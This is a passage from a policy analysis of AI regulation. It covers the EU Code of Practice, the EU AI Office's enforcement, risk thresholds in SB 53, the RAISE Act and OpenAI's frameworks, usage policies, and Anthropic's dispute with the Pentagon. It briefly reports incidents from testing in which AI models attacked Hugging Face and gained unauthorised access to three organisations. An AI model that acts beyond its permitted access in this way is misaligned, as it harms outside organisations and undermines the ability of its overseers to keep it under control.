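The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the safety and security work with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and the researcher Matthias Samwald. They had six vice-chairs. Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk, covering its assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. More than 1,400 people and organisations gave input, according to AI Frontiers.

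Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in spring 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. Civil society groups could send written comments and attend large online meetings, but they had fewer chances to argue a point directly with the drafters.

In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs, by contrast, presented the Code as the product of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, with difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They called it the best framework of its kind in the world. They also criticised the Commission that appointed them. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit expanded to 100 people, the Code reviewed regularly and whistleblowers better protected. They had drafted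 the Code assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic risk duties, and they warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

Both accounts can be true. Providers knew things about their models that the drafters needed to learn, and a code that no major developer would sign would have been of little use. But providers could also refuse to sign, which gave their objections more weight than a consumer group's. Their extra access does not prove that they got what they wanted. Outside evaluation and unredacted reports burden developers, and the code would probably have left them out if the companies had controlled the text. However, the companies still decide how much risk to accept, and that decision matters most to them.

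Pressure also came from outside the drafting process. AI Frontiers reports that the American government pushed back against the Code and that 46 technology chief executives asked for the duties to be paused for two years.

### Who signed?

More than two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was among them.

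Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Its willingness to sign this chapter despite those objections suggests that it did not expect the safety commitments to be much of a burden.

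Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any of the Code's chapters. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Signing would have obliged Meta to add at least one risk, loss of control, to its framework. Meta still had to comply with Article 55, but without signing the Code it had to persuade the Commission that its own approach was good enough.

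### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The AI Office can now demand information and evaluate a model directly. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can ask for access through a company's software interface, or even for source code, and can bring in independent experts. It can also order a company to change its practices or take a model off the market.

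The Office has few staff for this work. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The Office depends heavily on what companies tell it, and an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing use and test results.

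The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Office uses the Code to assess even companies that rejected it.

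The summer's incidents then became the main test. They included the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could use its strongest powers in extreme cases, to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

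Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By November, the Office was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

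Any such case will have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the exemption covers the summer's tests. Bloomberg's sources believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act does cover tests in real-world conditions, but by that it means planned trials of a system, and neither company planned for its models to attack anyone.

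Signatories to the Code promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, which supports the Commission's position. But the Code can only help a company show that it has met its duties under the Act, and cannot extend them. If the exemption applies, a company could break that promise without owing a fine. In California, the same promise in a published framework would be enforceable.

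## Which value judgments pass from company frameworks into law?

Both the EU Code and SB 53 leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies express that decision as capability thresholds and test scores, which makes a value judgment look technical. An evaluation can show that a model helps a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, but not how much of that danger people should have to accept, or whether it deserves more attention than the harm from a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants.

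A safety framework has to answer at least five questions of this kind, and so does any law that relies on one.

| Question | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Three tracked risks | Three kinds of incident | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies |
| How large must they be? | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | A "significant impact" on the EU market |
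| How likely? | Risk must be "sufficiently minimized" | Risk must be "foreseeable and material" | The company estimates the probability and decides what is acceptable |
| Compared with what? | The tools of 2021 for biology and, in some cases, rivals' models | Information already public | For some duties, models already on the market |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's management | The developer | The developer, though the AI Office can object |

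None of the three puts a number on likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25 per cent on defining the maximum risk it would accept. If a company doesn't state a maximum, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders can't easily see or dispute it.

Suppose one model carries a 1 in 100 chance each year of an incident that kills 60 people, and another carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 6,000. Both have an expected toll of 0.6 deaths a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only the second incident, while SB 53 could cover both if a court considered the risks material. Giving more weight to rare, large disasters than to more frequent, smaller ones is a moral judgment. There are good reasons for it, since a society may not recover from the larger disaster.

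The Code requires companies to state in their frameworks whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model, and a company can answer that they don't.

### Where did the figures for catastrophe come from?

Researchers and companies published numerical thresholds for extreme harm before any American legislature did. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes suggested in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) that an extreme risk could be defined by tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, used the same dollar figure but gave no number of deaths.

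| Date | Text | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | "Many", with no figure | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
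| September 2025 | SB 53, as signed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

Legislators set different figures from the companies'. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set its damage threshold at $500 million, hundreds of times lower than OpenAI's. The bill New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 set thresholds of $1 billion and 100 casualties, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). California later used the same $1 billion figure but lowered the casualty threshold to 50.

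New York then adopted California's figures. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the amended definition, which matches SB 53 almost word for word, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) says the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The most likely reason for the change is consistency between the two states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that closer alignment could make compliance easier for large developers. Consistency is a sensible aim, but it is not a reason to think either 50 or 100 is the better number.

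By 2026, wording was also passing from law into company frameworks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses both phrases, with slight changes, to define systemic risk.

### What changes between 50 deaths and thousands?

Two disasters that did not involve AI show how much the thresholds differ. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people and severely injured about 50. An attack of that size would just exceed California's threshold, but would fall short of New York's original one and far short of OpenAI's. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times California's threshold but a small fraction of OpenAI's.

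OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. A lower threshold means more tests and probably more delays to useful models, but it also protects people from disasters that most of them would call catastrophic.

The difference matters less when the same capability could cause a disaster of either size. For example, a model that helps a novice make a known nerve agent reaches OpenAI's High threshold whether the novice would kill 60 people or 6,000. The difference matters more when a company decides which dangers need a threshold, because a danger that could kill hundreds but not thousands may never get one.

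SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident. Fifty-one serious injuries in one attack would meet the threshold, but a thousand deaths would not if a chatbot contributed to them by separately encouraging a thousand users to harm themselves. The definition also counts a serious injury the same as a death. A legislature could defend each of these choices, but none follows from the science of AI.

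### Which dangers are on every list?

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and some form of losing control of a model appear in both the company texts and the legal ones.

| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Secondary list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | On critical infrastructure | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
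| Loss of control | Partly, through AI self-improvement | Partly, through serious crimes by a model under limited oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed | No | No | Yes |
| Discrimination, privacy, mental health | No | No | No | Examples to consider |
| Loss of jobs | No | No | No | Not named |

Some of the shared headings differ greatly in what they cover. SB 1047 counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure if a model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably not count, however much damage it did. The EU Code covers such an attack because its definition includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

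SB 1047 also had a general category for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such category, so it would not cover a new kind of disaster that fell outside its three headings unless legislators amended it.

Harmful manipulation is the clearest case of a law departing from a company's list of risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and three months later the final EU Code made manipulation a compulsory risk, defined as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI signed the Code, so European law has restored a risk that the company had dropped. The blogger Zvi had already objected to the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that the first framework's highest threshold for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. He accepted that society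 would have to respond to such a model, but not that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

### How did discrimination leave the EU's main list?

The EU's Code began with a broader list. The first draft, from November 2024, told companies to treat six risks as systemic, including large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the list to five but kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Privacy and child sexual abuse material were on a separate list of risks for companies to consider.

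The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to that second list and made the list optional. Only weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation remained compulsory. The text of the second draft shows that discrimination had not yet been moved, although *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates the move to that draft.

The drafters gave two reasons. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and they thought risks to fundamental rights did not fit this definition. They also thought other laws dealt with these risks better, including the EU's data protection law and its rules for online platforms.

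The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputed both. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, at least one kind of discrimination grows with capability. CDT also found gaps in the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

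5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that risks to rights depend on how a developer trains and adjusts its model. A business that only buys access to the model may be unable to correct them. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) similarly argue that developers are often the only people able to find abusive images in training data.

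The Act's wording could support either side. Its definition requires a link to advanced capabilities but also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. Recital 110, which explains the definition, names harmful bias and discrimination. The drafters had kept discrimination on the main list in two earlier drafts under the same definition. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors, two of whom took part in the drafting process, attribute the change to corporate pressure. They report that a workshop participant said requirements needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. This remark is evidence of an economic motive, but it does not show that companies dictated the change.

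The final Code removed the optional list. When companies look for further systemic risks, they must now draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and public mental health. Torchio and Goodger welcome this as the end of the hierarchy among risks. They link the mention of mental health to reports that flattery by chatbots contributed to delusions and self-harm.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) still ranks some risks above others. It lists four that count automatically. Any other risk counts only if the company finds that its model poses it, and the Code treats a specific link to high-impact capabilities as essential. A company could observe that weaker models discriminate too, conclude that discrimination is not specific to advanced models, and take the matter no further. Even if it does identify discrimination as a risk, it can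 replace measurable tiers with other criteria when tiers are unsuitable, which it can't do for the four named risks.

In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) objected to the words "large-scale" because they could sideline discrimination against small minorities. A threshold based on the number of people harmed always protects large groups more than small ones, but the right not to suffer discrimination exists partly to protect small groups.

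### Risk compared with what?

Some clauses compare a model's danger with the danger that would exist without it. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form".

The reasoning is that a developer should be responsible for the difference its model makes. If a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, withholding the answer protects nobody. But a model can also collect facts from dozens of papers, correct a user's mistakes and explain the next step. The words "substantially similar form" may account for this difference, since scattered papers are not much like a working recipe. A court would have to decide how similar the two must be.

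The choice of baseline can matter more than the limit. Suppose that 1 per cent of would-be attackers succeed with existing tools, and a rule allows any model that raises this rate by no more than half a percentage point. If each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten releases could raise the rate to 6 per cent without any developer breaking the rule. With a fixed baseline, the second release would fail because it would bring the rate to one point above the starting level.

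OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. California's exclusions largely avoid it too, because what a user can get from another frontier model does not count as public information. But if someone posted a model's answers online, a later developer could argue that they had become public.

Comparisons with rivals are more controversial. One example is OpenAI's clause on lowering its requirements after a competitor's release. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025 the company had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The clause rests on the moral claim that restraint has little value if the danger exists anyway. Many people would reject that claim in other settings. For example, they wouldn't excuse a shop for selling alcohol to children because the shop next door does too.

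No American legislature voted for that claim, but SB 53 gives it legal effect by requiring OpenAI to follow its framework, which includes the clause. OpenAI could therefore lower its safeguards after a rival's release and still comply with the law, provided it met the clause's conditions. Under SB 1047, by contrast, being less careful than its rivals could have counted against a developer.

The EU Code exempts a model from all the security commitments if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense where the concern is theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But when one company publishes the weights of a powerful model, the Code also allows every signatory with a weaker model to stop protecting that weaker model.

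The other comparison lets a company skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must raise no materially new scenario for harm. The company must know the reference model thoroughly, and there must be no reasonable grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable. But the reference model need not have passed the Code's own assessment if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The Code in effect presumes that those older models were safe enough. The exemption should matter less over time, as new models become too capable to qualify.

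### Expert agreement or the first authors' choices?

The same few dangers may recur because people who study AI agree on which harms are gravest. Weapons that can kill thousands of people, attacks on critical systems and models that escape control are all severe, fast and hard to reverse. Governments have also arrived at similar lists. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, seven weeks before OpenAI published its first framework. Legislators also changed what companies gave them, setting much lower casualty thresholds and, in the EU, keeping manipulation on the list.

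Alternatively, the lists may reflect what a small group of early authors chose to study. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung co-wrote the May 2023 paper on extreme risks, and both later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. The second draft of the Code listed considerations for choosing systemic risks. One was "established practice", meaning that model providers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess aspects of the risk. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists industry best practice and providers' experience among the things that informed it, along with research and international approaches.

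A rule that favours risks people already know how to test is practical, but it also favours risks that received attention earlier. Companies built tests for biological weapons because they worried about them, and those tests then made biological weapons easier to regulate. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company's comments on the first draft, warned that effort spent on the chosen categories could leave too little for risks with better recent evidence.

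Agreement on severity explains the weapons categories well, but not why discrimination was on the EU's main list in two drafts and absent from the third. Experts had not changed their minds in those few months. CDT points out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, included privacy and environmental harm among systemic risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace Recital 110, which refers to bias and privacy, to a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. The experts and governments behind those texts had therefore recognised more kinds of harm than the four the Code made compulsory.

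Leaving a harm off the list does not make it legal. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply to businesses that use AI, and they may be a better way to deal with a biased hiring decision than a rule designed for biological weapons. But those laws often operate after someone has been harmed, and the victim may not know that a model was involved. In their safety frameworks, by contrast, developers promise to look for dangers before release. Under the Code, even independent evaluators test a model for the systemic risks the developer has identified, so a risk the developer overlooks may go untested.

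## When do usage policies acquire legal force?

Lawmakers have codified usage policies far less than safety frameworks. None of the laws described so far requires a developer to have or enforce a usage policy.

A usage policy binds customers by contract, but the contract mainly protects the developer. If a customer uses the model for fraud, the developer can close the account, but the victim usually has no claim under the contract if the developer fails to act.

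### Disclosure in California and the EU

California's SB 53 requires transparency reports to state "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses of the frontier model" (section 22757.12), but it does not require developers to impose any. The law's duty to comply covers only the safety framework, so a developer that lists a ban on political campaigning and never enforces it has not broken that duty.

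The report describes the policy only as it stood when the developer released the model. If the developer drops a restriction a month later, the section does not require a new report or a justification, although it does require a justification for a material change to the framework. The words "generally applicable" also seem to exclude terms negotiated with a single customer, such as an army.

SB 53 could give a usage policy legal force indirectly. It bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might include a false claim that the developer blocks users who seek help with biological weapons. If a developer's safety framework lists enforcement of its usage policy as a safeguard, failing to enforce the policy could also breach the framework. Most of a typical usage policy deals with harms short of catastrophe, which neither possibility covers.

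The EU's AI Act requires a provider to include "the acceptable use policies applicable" in both its documentation for the AI Office (Annex XI) and the information it gives businesses that build on its model (Annex XII). On the Code's model documentation form, the provider can link to the policy, supply a copy, or answer that it has none.

Signatories promise to keep this documentation up to date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, so it should reflect later changes better than a Californian report does. But providers give it to business customers and, on request, to the AI Office, and the public has no right to see it. Neither annex specifies what a policy must forbid or requires the provider to apply it. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms to enforce their own terms diligently.

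### When is an unenforced rule a deception?

To win a deception case against a company over a policy it did not apply, the state generally has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that mattered to them.

The wording of a usage policy can make it difficult to sue the developer for deception. "You may not use our model to harass people" is only an instruction to customers. A state would have more to test if the policy included a claim about the company's own conduct, such as "We monitor for harassment and remove offenders." In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely advertising that AI moderation filtered out bullying. The company paid $5 million to settle. The case rested on its marketing, so a company that bans bullying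 without promising to look for it would be harder to sue.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on a similar legal theory, but it concerns how the company ran its own tests, so it is a closer precedent for safety frameworks than for rules that bind customers. If the state wins, however, developers could face the same kind of claim over their public assurances about how they police their users.

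### Did chatbot laws borrow from company policies?

Legislators have also regulated some of the subjects that usage policies cover. Two early examples are New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, and California's SB 243, in force since January 2026. Both cover chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship.

| Subject | Earlier company rules | The two state laws |
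|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | OpenAI banned content promoting self-harm by 2022 | The operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service |
| Sexual content and minors | Policies commonly banned sexual material involving children | California requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
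| Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI | OpenAI required this of its customers' chatbots in 2023 | New York requires reminders every three hours for all users, and California requires them for known minors |

The companies' rules came first, but this does not show that legislators copied them. Neither statute cites a company's policy, and both impose a different kind of duty. A usage policy restricts what customers may do, whereas these laws regulate how operators treat customers who may be in danger. The laws apply even when the customer has not misused the chatbot, as when a teenager tells it that he wants to die.

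The overlap also has simpler explanations. Legislators were responding to deaths, including that of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Search engines and social networks had been showing helpline numbers for years, so the crisis referral probably came from that wider practice. California legislated on disclosure before OpenAI adopted its rule, barring bots in 2018 from misleading people about their artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

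Showing that a law borrowed from a usage policy would require distinctive wording that appears in both, or a bill analysis or drafter's statement that names the policy. Similar subject matter alone is weak evidence.

California reused the method of SB 53 in SB 243, which requires the operator of a companion chatbot to write its own suicide protocol and publish details of it. Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. On the day he signed it, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred offering a companion chatbot to children if it was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers.

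### Anthropic's two restrictions on the US military

A government can also give a usage policy legal force by accepting it in a contract. The US Department of Defense accepted Anthropic's usage policy for about two years.

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically or see how the military was using Claude, so the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

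In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI would expand surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term.

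The Department's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had banned, mass surveillance of Americans (which he called illegal) and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about the two uses than about who should make the final decision about them.

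On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government acted over the following week.

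| Measure | Intended effect | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, 27 February | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's technology | Blocked in August |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | Struck down in August |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement code, March | Excludes Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Struck down in August |
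| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, March | Removes Claude from the Department's systems and from contractors' work for it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy required human control. After public criticism, the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, tied to existing law.

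The two companies named similar dangers, but Anthropic's bans would have applied even to uses the law allowed, while OpenAI's limits mostly repeat what the law or Department policy already required. OpenAI said its contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so the government could not loosen the limits later by changing the rules. If so, the contract contains a static reference in which a company adopts the government's text.

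OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards around the models. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that the press obtained. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost, but he had identified a real difference, which was that the Department had accepted limits based on its own categories and rejected those based on a company's.

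### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington exclusive power to review designations under the 2018 law. The courts reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, and that Anthropic was not one. The Department had worked with the same two bans in place for two years without recording any supply chain concern. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under-secretary who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

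The appeals court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), interpreted the 2018 law as covering the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The judges also gave different weight to the same facts. Lin treated it as decisive that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. The appeals court answered that the Department will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. The Department had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that Amodei had confirmed to the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The appeals court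 majority listed the episode among the Department's reasons for doubt and found that, overall, the Department had "ample support" for its decision.

On free speech, the appeals court held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. This conflicts with Lin's finding about the government's motive. The courts disagreed less about the statutes, since the appeals court's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

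Neither court held that the government must accept a supplier's usage policy. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose another vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The courts have not settled whether the government may also label a company a security risk for insisting on its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

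Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security, because a buyer can read a published restriction before signing but may not discover a hidden defect until the middle of an operation. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's best answer is that a supplier that openly restricts two uses might also train a later model to refuse them, and the Department might not find out until it needed the model.

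On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

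California has moved towards using its own contracts to encourage AI companies to adopt policies. In March 2026, California's *Executive Order N-5-26* gave state departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which AI suppliers would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. As in SB 53, the state would choose the topics and each company would supply the content. The order also requires a state official to review new federal supply chain designations and, if one is improper, to help departments keep buying from the designated company.

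### Should a company's rules limit an elected government?

Supporters of the Department argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court's majority made this point, writing that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that a supplier should not keep control over the lawful uses of a mission-critical system.

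Terms like "mass surveillance" also have no settled boundary, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to interpret them. According to the under-secretary, Anthropic's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

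Hegseth overstated what Anthropic could do when he accused it of seeking a "veto power" over military decisions. The company could withhold only its own product, and he had told its leaders that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The charge would be more serious if only one company could supply the technology, or if every leading developer insisted on the same restriction. With so few frontier developers, that could happen, and a handful of executives would then set limits that no legislature had approved.

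A developer also deserves to be heard because it knows what its model does badly. This argument supports Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons better than its ban on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is a technical question, and the Department can check the developer's answer with its own tests. But Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on the political question of whether the government should be allowed to compile legally obtained data about millions of Americans.

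The defence of the surveillance ban is different. The executive is only one part of an elected government, and a term allowing any lawful use lets the Department do whatever Congress has not yet prohibited, including things that were impractical when Congress last considered the subject. A supplier that refuses such a term can give legislators time to decide. But this protection is weak, because it covers only one company's product and lasts only until that company changes its mind or the government buys elsewhere. A statute would bind every agency, whichever model it used.

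Even someone who thinks the Department should control how it uses AI could object to the penalty. Anthropic said the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Companies may respond by dropping restrictions before anyone asks them to, including ones the government would have accepted.

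Lawyers also disagree about whether the Constitution protects usage rules themselves. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) calls Anthropic's stance principled but argues that refusing to allow a use is not speech. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026), a guest post on the same site, replies that the Department's demand would have required Anthropic to create new models that would do the work. On this view, that would be compelled expression under *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not force a web designer to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards.

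If training a model to refuse a request is protected expression, developers could use that argument against the Pentagon and also against a law that requires their chatbots to refuse requests for help with suicide.

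## What does the regulation of content moderation show about codifying platform rules?

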